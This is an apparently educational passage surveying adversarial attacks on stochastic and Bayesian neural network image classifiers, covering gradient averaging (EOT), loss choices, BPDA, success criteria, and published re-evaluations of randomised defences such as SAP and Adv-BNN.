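# Adversarial attacks on stochastic and Bayesian neural networks

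## What is a random neural network, and when has an attack on one succeeded?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score for each of several classes. Most networks always return the same scores for the same image, but a stochastic neural network draws random numbers for each prediction, so its scores vary. Some researchers build such networks to measure uncertainty, since the spread of the outputs gives an idea of how far to trust them. The main example is the Bayesian neural network (BNN), which has a probability distribution over its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) instead of fixed values. Other researchers add randomness as a defence because they expect a function that keeps changing to be harder to attack.

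These attacks use adversarial examples, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as modified inputs that stay similar to the original but alter the model's prediction. The attacker targets the trained model and does not interfere with its training. An attack on an ordinary network has clearly worked if the label is wrong. But a random network may label the same modified image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so anyone claiming success has to specify which runs count and how the system combines their results.

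### Attacks on an ordinary network

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for its true label and $f$ for the network. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the scores fit the label; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\text{maximise } \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

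The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change $\delta$. A limit of $\varepsilon$ on the $\ell_\infty$ norm means that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, while a limit on the $\ell_2$ norm restricts the Euclidean length of the whole change. Both stand in for "too small for a person to notice", which is hard to formalise, as Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) concede in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, use the customary $\ell_\infty$ limits for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 for FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

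*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. If each of $n$ pixels moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the output shifts by about 3.9. If each pixel instead moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the output would typically shift by about 0.14. An attack therefore depends on having the right direction, which comes from the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel.

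The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, takes the whole allowance in one step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the permitted region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

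$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^t),y))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the pulling back.

A two-pixel example shows the difference between FGSM and PGD. Let $x = (0.50,\ 0.20)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.10$, and suppose the gradient at $x$ is $(3,\ -1)$. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient and returns $(0.60,\ 0.10)$. PGD with $\alpha = 0.04$ moves first to $(0.54,\ 0.16)$. Suppose the gradient there is $(2,\ 0.5)$, so its second component has changed sign. The next step gives $(0.58,\ 0.20)$, and a third step with the same signs gives $(0.62,\ 0.24)$. The projection clips this to $(0.60,\ 0.24)$, so PGD ends up increasing the second pixel, which FGSM had moved in the wrong direction.

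Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD up to 100,000 times from random points around the same image. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. But their networks were deterministic, so the gradient at each step came from the same function that later classified the image, which isn't guaranteed with a random network.

### Where the randomness enters

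Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, define a stochastic classifier as a function $f(x,\Theta)$ of the input and a random vector $\Theta$. Its prediction is the expected output $\mathbb{E}_\Theta[f(x,\Theta)]$, and its label is the class with the highest expected score. Nobody can usually compute that expectation exactly, so the system takes $S$ draws $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_S$ and averages, which gives the Monte Carlo estimate

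$$\frac{f(x,\theta_1)+f(x,\theta_2)+\dots+f(x,\theta_S)}{S}.$$

Once a draw is fixed, what remains is an ordinary network with ordinary gradients. The random vector can stand for quite different things:

- In a BNN it is the full set of weights, which the system draws afresh from the distribution learned from the data.
- Dropout sets each activation (the output of an internal unit) to zero with some probability during training. Engineers normally switch it off for prediction; if they leave it on, every prediction uses a different thinned network. DropConnect masks individual weights instead, as *probly* (2026), a paper on software for uncertainty-aware learning, explains.
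- Noise can go into the input or the inner layers. Pinot and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the image and pass the result to a fixed classifier.
- A defence can transform the input at random before classifying it. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, describe systems that first corrupt the image with noise and then use a generative model to clean it.
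- The system can pick a whole model at random. In the randomised ensemble of *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), model $f_i$ answers with probability $\alpha_i$.

Not all of these systems average. The randomised ensemble returns the label of whichever model it picked, and the classifier that Pinot and colleagues describe likewise samples a label from the distribution it outputs. Randomised smoothing, in the version that Lucas and colleagues test, classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a majority vote. An attacker has to know which rule a system uses, because a change that fools a system using one rule may not fool a system that uses another.

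### Bayesian networks and their inference methods

A Bayesian modeller starts from a prior distribution $p(w)$ over the weights $w$, and after seeing the data $\mathcal{D}$ updates it by Bayes' rule to the posterior, $p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)$. Weights that fit the data well gain probability. The prediction for a new input averages over all of them:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw .$$

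These averaged class probabilities are the posterior predictive mean. If all wrong labels are equally bad, the best decision is the class with the highest average probability (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*). In practice, the system averages over a limited number of weight draws.

Drawing from the posterior is hard because a network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights and the posterior has no usable formula. Four approximations recur in the literature on attacks.

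Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over a landscape shaped by the posterior and records its positions. If it runs for long enough, it produces draws from the true posterior. But Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) report in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that a single draw can take tens of thousands of passes over the training data, and they spread the work over 512 specialised processors.

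Mean-field variational inference approximates the exact posterior with a simpler distribution, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. Training adjusts the means and variances to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced a widely used version, Bayes by Backprop. Sampling from the fitted distribution takes little compute, but the distribution ignores correlations between weights and usually covers only one of the posterior's many peaks.

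*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which interprets a network trained with dropout as an approximate BNN. The user leaves dropout on after training, runs the input through the network $T$ times and averages the outputs. The benchmark in *probly* uses 100 runs and a dropout rate of 0.5.

Function-space variational inference is motivated by users caring about what a network computes, which is hard to express beliefs about through individual weights. In *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore measure the KL divergence between distributions over functions. To make this computable, they replace the network with a linear approximation around its mean weights and compare the two distributions at a finite set of input points. The modeller can then directly specify high uncertainty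 far from the training data. The trained network still predicts by sampling weights.

The interpretation of any robustness result depends on the inference method used. Izmailov and colleagues found that approximations that need less compute than HMC can predict about as well on ordinary test data while producing noticeably different predictive distributions. A successful attack on a mean-field network therefore shows that the approximation failed, but not whether the true posterior would have failed too.

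### The attacked function and the deciding function

An attacker must draw samples from a stochastic network to compute a gradient. Däubener and Fischer call these the attack samples, $\mathcal{A}$, and compute the perturbation $\delta$ for the averaged network $f^{\mathcal{A}}$. The defender later classifies $x+\delta$ with new samples, the inference samples $\mathcal{I}$, and so uses a different function, $f^{\mathcal{I}}$. Feng and colleagues, for example, use 10 samples at each attack step and 100 for the final prediction.

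A small invented case shows how the mismatch can spoil an attack. Suppose the network has two equally likely draws, and that for each one the true class leads its only rival by a margin that depends linearly on the change $\delta = (\delta_1,\delta_2)$:

$$\text{first draw: } 0.09 - 1.0\,\delta_1 - 0.3\,\delta_2, \qquad \text{second draw: } 0.09 + 0.6\,\delta_1 - 0.9\,\delta_2 .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best attack on the first draw is $(0.1,\ 0.1)$, which lowers its margin to $-0.04$, so it misclassifies the input. The second draw still classifies correctly under that attack, with a margin of $0.06$. The attack $(-0.1,\ 0.1)$ lowers the second draw's margin to $-0.06$, but the first draw then classifies correctly. The average of the two margins is $0.09 - 0.2\,\delta_1 - 0.6\,\delta_2$, which never falls below $0.01$ within the limit, so the average has no adversarial example even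 though each network alone has one.

That is the most favourable case for the defender. The draws often share a weakness, which an attacker can find by averaging gradients over several draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT).

### What counts as success

The natural test of an attack on a BNN is whether the modified input changes the averaged prediction. Feng and colleagues compute robust accuracy this way, as the share of attacked inputs for which the true class still has the highest posterior predictive mean. Wicker and colleagues use "decision robustness" for the corresponding guarantee that no permitted change to the input alters the decision.

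If the system answers from a single random draw, the attacker can only raise the chance of an error. Pinot and colleagues therefore define the attack as a search for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises the expected error over the classifier's randomness. An input that produces a wrong label 60% of the time counts as 0.6 of a success.

Some attackers need the system to err only once. Lucas and colleagues consider one who submits the same input repeatedly until that happens. If each answer is independently correct with probability $p$, all $N$ answers are correct with probability $p^N$, so the attacker succeeds within $N$ attempts with probability $1-p^N$.

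An adversarial input can succeed by one of these criteria and fail by another. The table below shows this for two invented inputs to a two-class network with five equally likely draws.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class in each draw | 0.95, 0.95, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.05 |
| Average over all five | 0.65 (attack fails) | 0.45 (attack succeeds) |
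| Chance that one random draw errs | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of at least one error in five single-draw tries | 99% | 67% |

Input A doesn't fool the averaged prediction, because two draws that are confidently right outweigh three that are narrowly wrong, but it would fool a majority vote. Input B fools the average because one draw is badly wrong, though a system that answers from a single draw would usually be right.

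Real systems average over a finite number of random draws, so even the averaged label can vary. Whether one draw or many is safer depends on the input. On input B, a defender answers correctly 80% of the time with one draw, 33% with the average of five independent draws, and less than 1% with the average of a hundred. On input A, the corresponding figures are 40%, 92% and practically 100%.

Other published figures measure the robustness of individual networks drawn from the posterior. Wicker and colleagues define probabilistic robustness as the probability that such a network withstands every permitted change. The attacker in effect sees the draw before picking the change. In the two-draw case above, probabilistic robustness is zero because each network has a weak point, even though no single input fools more than one of them and the average is safe on every permitted input. *Statistical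 Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same kind of quantity, treating each posterior draw as a deterministic network and applying existing verification tools to it. The test in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) similarly runs FGSM separately against each of 100 posterior networks and pools the outcomes. These figures are not comparable with the robust accuracy of an averaged prediction.

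Random networks also make mistakes on unmodified inputs, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with repeated tries. If a network mislabels a clean image in 1% of runs, it has a 63% chance of mislabeling it at least once in a hundred runs. An attack's success rate over many tries therefore means little without the clean image's error rate over the same number of tries.

### What the attacker knows

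NIST sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and may only be able to submit inputs and read the output labels, sometimes with confidence scores. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights, or has data resembling the training set. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case.

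For a BNN, full knowledge includes the posterior. Feng and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the whole model and can take any number of posterior draws, but does not know which draws the defender will use for the final prediction. If the defender fixes the random seed and the attacker learns it, the network becomes deterministic to the attacker. Lucas and colleagues build deterministic versions of random defences by resetting the seed before every prediction, to find out how much of the protection came from the randomness.

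An attacker who sees only the network's outputs has no gradients to average, and two identical queries may return different labels, so estimating the network's average behaviour takes many queries. The persistent attacker described by Lucas and colleagues needs only the label returned by each query, not this estimate.

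## How does an attacker get a useful gradient from a random network?

PGD needs a gradient at every step, and a random network returns a different one each time. The attacker wants the gradient of the network's average behaviour, and usually estimates it by averaging over several draws at each step. Researchers have disagreed about what to average and how to handle parts of the system that have no derivative. Some published robustness figures have changed a great deal as a result.

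### Why one draw misleads

The earlier network with two equally likely draws had an average margin of $0.09 - 0.2\,\delta_1 - 0.6\,\delta_2$. If the limit on each pixel's change rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the average gains an adversarial example, because the change $(0.12,\ 0.12)$ lowers its margin to $-0.006$. But an attacker who uses only the second draw's gradient moves the first pixel the wrong way and ends at $(-0.12,\ 0.12)$, where the average margin is $0.042$ and the label is still correct.

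Taking one new draw of the weights at each step doesn't necessarily fix this. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) attacked their Bayesian network this way in *Adv-BNN* and argued that the noise cancels over many steps by the law of large numbers. That argument is reasonable if each step is proportional to the gradient, but PGD usually keeps only the signs. In the example, the two draws are equally likely and push the first pixel in opposite directions. With steps of 0.04, the pixel moves at random among seven positions between $-0.12$ and $0.12$, and only the highest fools the average, so even a long attack has about a one in seven chance of ending there. If the attacker averages the two gradients before taking the sign, PGD reaches that position in three steps.

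### Expectation over transformation

EOT first appeared in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which addressed the tendency of adversarial images in the physical world to stop working when the viewpoint changes. The paper treats such changes as random transformations of the input and optimises the expected result over them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the method to attack defences that randomise their own predictions.

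Let $\ell(x,\theta)$ be the quantity that the attacker wants to raise, computed on a single draw $\theta$ with density $p(\theta)$. Then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[\ell(x,\theta)] = \nabla_x\!\int \ell(x,\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta = \int \nabla_x \ell(x,\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\nabla_x \ell(x,\theta)] .$$

The gradient can move inside the integral because $p(\theta)$ doesn't depend on $x$ (and $\ell$ is smooth enough). The gradient of the expectation is therefore the expectation of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate by averaging ordinary gradients over $K$ draws. This works for BNN weights, dropout masks with a fixed rate and Gaussian noise on the input. If the distribution of the draws depends on the input, the formula needs an extra term.

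The full attack, PGD with EOT, runs as follows:

1. Start at the original input $x$, or at a random point within the limit $\varepsilon$.
2. Take $K$ fresh draws $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ of the network's randomness.
3. Run the current input through all $K$ resulting networks, compute the loss and backpropagate to get a gradient estimate $\hat g$.
4. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of $\hat g$.
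5. Pull the result back into the permitted region, and into the range of valid pixel values.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for $T$ steps, then test the final input on new inference samples.

Each image requires $K \times T$ forward and backward passes, compared with $T$ for plain PGD. *DRIFT* (2025), a defence paper, tests $K = 5$, 10 and 20.

The draws in step 2 should normally be new each time, because an attacker who reuses the same few may find a change that fools the network only on those draws. Even with new draws, the attacker optimises against an average, while the network answers using particular draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) therefore classes EOT as a transfer attack, at least against systems that answer from a single random run.

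### The loss of the average and the average loss

Step 3 leaves open how to combine the $K$ outputs. Let $p_k$ be the probability that draw $k$ gives to the true class. With cross-entropy, the attacker can raise either of two quantities:

$$\text{loss of the average: } -\log\frac{p_1+\dots+p_K}{K}, \qquad \text{average loss: } -\frac{\log p_1+\dots+\log p_K}{K}.$$

Their gradients are

$$-\frac{\nabla p_1+\dots+\nabla p_K}{p_1+\dots+p_K} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{\nabla p_1}{p_1}+\dots+\frac{\nabla p_K}{p_K}\right).$$

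The second formula divides each draw's gradient by the probability that draw gives the true class. A draw for which this probability is already near zero therefore gets a very large weight, even though the attacker has little left to gain from it.

Suppose the true class has probability 0.9 in one draw and 0.02 in another, and the rest is split among the wrong classes so that the true class still has the highest average probability, 0.46. Suppose also that the true-class logit (the raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities) depends on a different input in each draw, with slope 1. The derivative of the true-class probability $p$ with respect to this logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for the first draw and 0.0196 for the second.

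The average loss has gradient sizes $(1-0.9)/2 = 0.05$ for the first draw and $(1-0.02)/2 = 0.49$ for the second, so a step along its gradient acts almost entirely on the second draw, which is already fooled. The loss of the average has gradient sizes $0.09/0.92 \approx 0.098$ and $0.0196/0.92 \approx 0.021$, so a step along its gradient acts mainly on the first. A step of Euclidean length 1 lowers the average probability from 0.46 to 0.449 if it follows the gradient of the average loss, and to 0.394 if it follows the gradient of the loss of the average.

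If the attacker uses only the signs of the gradients, both gradients give the same step here, because each input affects only one draw. The steps can differ when draws share an input. Suppose raising one pixel lowers the first draw's logit and raises the second's by the same amount. An attacker using the loss of the average would then raise that pixel, while one using the average loss would lower it.

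Feng and colleagues recommend using the loss of the averaged prediction to attack BNNs. They call averaged gradients the weaker attack for convex losses, which include cross-entropy as a function of the probabilities. A BNN classifies by the averaged probabilities, so the loss of the average measures what the attacker wants to change. Averaged gradients instead follow the average loss, which by Jensen's inequality is always at least as large and can rise a lot while the averaged prediction hardly changes. This argument doesn't apply to a system that predicts from a single draw, because the attacker then wants to raise the expected error, which neither loss measures directly.

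The distinction disappears for a linear loss. The margin loss, a common choice, is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. If the same wrong class has the highest wrong-class logit in every draw, averaging before or after the subtraction gives the same result. In the example, both draws have a gradient of size 0.5. If that class changes between draws, the two results can differ because the maximum is not linear.

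### A small bias from sampling

The attacker can't compute the true loss of the average, only the loss of an average over $K$ draws. The sample average is right in expectation, but its logarithm isn't. An unluckily low sample average raises the loss by more than an equally unlucky high one lowers it, so the estimate is too high on average, and its gradient leans towards the draws that are already fooled. If the two draws in the example are equally likely and the attacker samples them at random, the expected values are:

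| Draws per step | Expected loss | Expected gradient sizes (first draw, second draw) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 0.050, 0.490 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.074, 0.256 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.097, 0.028 |
| No limit | 0.78 | 0.098, 0.021 |

With one draw, there is nothing to average inside the logarithm, so the attack is on the average loss, whichever formula the code uses. With ten draws, the bias is already small, even though the two draws in this example disagree about as strongly as two draws can.

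Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, compared four attack objectives. The defence they attacked applies random transformations, such as blurring, rotation and colour changes, to several copies of the image and averages the resulting probabilities. They tuned the transformations to make the defence as strong as they could, then attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Averaging the cross-entropy loss, the usual form of EOT, gave the weakest attack. Cross-entropy on the averaged probabilities did better. The two strongest attacks averaged the logits, one with cross-entropy and one with the margin loss.

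Logits work better for the attacker even when the defence averages probabilities, probably because they don't flatten out when a draw is confident. A probability of 0.999 has a slope $p(1-p)$ of only about 0.001 with respect to its logit. Confident draws therefore add little to the gradient of the loss on the averaged probability, although they are the ones the attacker most needs to change.

The full attack reduced accuracy from 89.0% on clean images to 6.3%, while the usual EOT attack left it at 70.8%. The new loss was only part of the difference, because the full attack also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections and replaced plain gradient steps with AggMo, an optimiser that combines several running averages of past gradients. Accuracy fell to 23% with AggMo and the old loss, but only to 51% with the new loss and the shortcut weighting but no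 momentum. Momentum plausibly helps so much because it carries information from earlier draws, so each step effectively averages over more of them. On CIFAR-10 the gain was much smaller, with accuracy falling from 33.8% to 29.9%.

The same experiments show that attack software designed for ordinary networks can work poorly on random ones. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, left accuracy at 85.5% on Imagenette even with ten draws per gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this partly to AutoAttack stopping at the first misclassification, which on a random network may only be the result of an unlucky draw.

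### Attacking a smoothed classifier

In randomised smoothing, a base network votes on many noisy copies of the image. The vote count is hard to attack directly, because each vote is all or nothing and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, replace the votes with the base network's probabilities $F$ and run PGD on

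$$-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[F(x+\eta)_y\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

which is the loss of the average. An earlier paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had suggested the average loss instead and found it ineffective. Salman and colleagues point out that it solves a different problem: it looks for an adversarial example of the base network that survives noise, when the attacker needs one that lowers the smoothed probability of the true class.

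The attack estimates the expectation from $m$ noise samples. Unlike the loop above, it reuses the same samples at every step, which is expected to stabilise it. On CIFAR-10, with 20 steps and a single noise sample, the attack did worse than plain PGD on the base network. It grew stronger as $m$ increased to 128, but more samples brought no noticeable improvement.

They also tried an estimator without the bias. The logarithm doesn't change where the best attack lies, so the attacker can minimise the smoothed probability itself. A result known as Stein's lemma expresses its gradient without any derivative of $F$:

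$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[F(x+\eta)_y] = \mathbb{E}_\eta\!\left[\frac{\eta}{\sigma^2}\,F(x+\eta)_y\right].$$

The attacker tries random noise and moves away from the noise vectors that leave the true class with a high probability. This estimate is right on average, needs no backpropagation, and would work even on the votes. But the attack was much weaker than the biased version, probably because the estimates vary too much from sample to sample. A steadier gradient therefore seems worth the bias in the logarithm.

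Smoothed classifiers also allow an unusual check on the attack. They have a provable lower bound on their accuracy under any attack within the limit, apart from a small chance of error in the estimate. Salman and colleagues compared the accuracy under their attack with this bound, and the gap narrowed as they used more noise samples. Most random networks have no such bound, so high accuracy under attack may only mean that the attack was poor.

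### When part of the system has no derivative

Averaging doesn't help if the gradient of each draw is useless. For example, some defences round pixel values before classification. The rounding function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation through it returns zeros. Athalye and colleagues introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such steps. The attacker runs the real system forwards, but replaces the step with a smooth function that approximates it when computing the gradient.

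If the step is a preprocessor $g$ that returns nearly the same image, $g(x)\approx x$, the simplest substitute is the identity, whose derivative is 1. Then

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

Suppose $g$ rounds a pixel from 0.537 to 0.5. The attacker computes the slope of the classifier at 0.5 and uses it to update the original pixel at 0.537. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in the forward pass as well, the attack was much less effective against the defences they tried, and it failed against some.

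When the step is also random, the attacker can combine BPDA with EOT. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, write out this combination for a defence that cleans the image with a long random process. Let $\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_K$ be $K$ randomly cleaned copies of the current input. The gradient is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_{\hat x_k}\,\mathcal{L}\!\left(\frac{f(\hat x_1)+\dots+f(\hat x_K)}{K},\ y\right),$$

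where $f$ returns logits. The attacker takes the loss on the averaged logits, finds its gradient at each cleaned copy, averages these gradients and applies the result to the original input. Hill and colleagues add a warning about the final test. Some of their images changed label from run to run when the defence averaged about 10 copies, but were consistently correct with about 150. An attacker who tests with few copies may count such images as successes when the averaged classifier is right.

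The quality of the substitute matters a great deal. An earlier evaluation of BaRT, a defence that applies a large set of random transformations, trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used the imitations for BPDA. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and compared the options, each time with EOT and 40 steps:

| Source of the gradient | Full defence | Only transformations with a derivative |
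|---|---|---|
| Trained imitations for most steps | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every step | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients, with imitations only where needed | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The figures are accuracies under attack, and the clean accuracy was about 88% in both cases. Attacks that used the trained imitations did worse than attacks that ignored the transformations. One reason is that each imitation was too small to move a pixel more than about ten places, so it couldn't reproduce a crop. An evaluation that relied on the imitations would have greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

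### The 2018 attacks on randomised defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Two of the seven depended mainly on randomness at prediction time.

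The first was stochastic activation pruning (SAP), which *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) proposed as an add-on for trained networks. In each layer, SAP samples activations with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their size. It sets the activations it never picks to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. The output is an average over several runs.

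The original paper had already averaged gradients, over 100 draws in a one-step attack and over 10 draws per step in an iterated one. On CIFAR-10, the iterated attack only lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 76.7% when each pixel could change by up to 4 on the 0–255 scale. But in the same paper, an attack computed on the original network without SAP lowered the defended network's accuracy to 50.8%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who ignores the defence shouldn't do better than one who takes it into account, unless the gradients through the defence are poor.

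Athalye and colleagues fixed a numerical problem that made the gradients explode, then also used 10 draws per step. They reported 9% accuracy at a limit of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031 (about 8 on the 0–255 scale). Accuracy at the larger limit was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong all ten times out of ten.

Dhillon and Carlini (2020) corrected that result in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explaining that the attackers' version of SAP had left out the averaging over runs. To restore the clean accuracy of about 83%, the attackers had doubled the number of activations sampled in each layer, which made the network less random. With the correct setting and predictions averaged over 100 runs, the 2018 attack no longer worked. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it produced the attacker's target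 label less than half the time, while adversarial examples from the undefended network did so 70% of the time.

In the erratum, Dhillon and Carlini nevertheless broke SAP with a form of BPDA, running the defended network forwards and using the undefended network for the gradient. Accuracy fell to 0.1% at the same limit of 0.031, so SAP offered almost no protection. Averaging SAP's own gradients hadn't been enough to show this, which they attribute to gradient masking. Part of the problem may be that SAP's sampling probabilities depend on the activations, and so on the input, in which case averaged gradients leave out a term. They also warn that BPDA uses an incorrect gradient and often makes attacks less effective, so its success here doesn't make it a general replacement for EOT.

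*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) introduced the second random defence. It resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it with zeros to 331 pixels, placing the image at a random position. This allows about 12,500 patterns. In the paper's experiments, adversarial examples from iterated attacks transferred poorly between patterns, even when there were only four. The strongest attack tested optimised over a small fixed set of patterns and reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images that the network had originally classified correctly. The paper described an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible.

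EOT doesn't need to try every pattern, because a fresh sample at each step is enough. Athalye and colleagues found that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set. With EOT, they reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at a limit of 0.031. They tested 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target, and every attack succeeded even under the ten-out-of-ten rule. This is much stronger evidence for EOT than the SAP result, since the random patterns here don't depend on what the image shows and every pattern goes through the same classifier.

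### The re-test of Adv-BNN

Liu and colleagues' Adv-BNN combines a mean-field BNN with adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. On STL-10, a dataset of 96-by-96-pixel photographs, they reported 37.6% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.035, against 27.4% for an ordinary adversarially trained network. At 0.07, the figures were 21.1% and 7.0%. Their attack used one weight draw per step, and on another dataset they found that increasing the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 made little difference.

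Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, first reproduced these results by running the original attack on the released STL-10 model. He then changed the attack to average the gradient over several weight draws at each step. Both attacks ran for 150 steps, and the BNN averaged 40 draws to make its predictions. He also retuned the ordinary network's adversarial training and trained a new Adv-BNN on examples from the averaged attack.

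| Network | Clean | Limit 0.035: one draw per step | Limit 0.035: averaged | Limit 0.07: one draw per step | Limit 0.07: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN, as released | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The ordinary network has no randomness to average over, so it has one result for each perturbation limit. Under the averaged attack, the released Adv-BNN lost its advantage over the ordinary network at a limit of 0.035 and fell slightly behind it at 0.07. Running the attacks for more steps didn't make them more successful, which counts against the idea that enough steps with single draws have the same effect as averaging.

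The comment covers only one dataset, because problems in the published code ruled out the others, and it doesn't state how many draws the attack averaged over. Part of the gap between the BNN and the ordinary network also closed because the retuned ordinary network was better than the one Liu and colleagues used. But Zimmermann averaged the gradients of single-draw losses, so an attack on the loss of the averaged output might have lowered the BNN's figures further.

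*Learn2Perturb* (2020) later attacked an Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10 with 80 draws per step and still measured 51.2% robust accuracy. This result doesn't show that the random weights helped, because adversarial training also protects networks without randomness. For example, Athalye and colleagues could only reduce the accuracy of an ordinary adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 to 47%, with perturbations limited to 0.031.

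## How many samples does an attack need, and what do they cost?

Averaging gradients over several samples of a random network makes an attack on it stronger, but multiplies the computation by the number of samples. An attack with 40 steps and 10 samples per step makes 400 forward and backward passes per image. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) compare attacks by the product of steps and samples per step in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, so 10 steps with 5 samples each count the same as 50 steps with one.

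The number of steps times the number of samples per step measures computation, which isn't always the same as waiting time. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* points out that an attacker with enough memory can process all the samples for one step in parallel, so 40 steps with 10 samples each take only 40 rounds. The steps must run in sequence because each one starts from the result of the last. If other images already fill the memory, the attacker needs all 400 rounds.

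Attacking a stochastic network can take a lot of computation. In their attack on random image transformations, Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off, whereas about 10 are usually enough for an ordinary network. With 10 samples per step, that comes to more than 10,000 passes per image. Adversarial training has the same problem. Sitawarin and colleagues had enough computing power for only 50 steps during training, and the defence's robust accuracy on Imagenette rose from 6.3% to 8.7%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 29.9% to 41.3%, still below the 45.3% and 46.9% of two adversarially trained networks without randomness.

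### How samples change the direction of the attack

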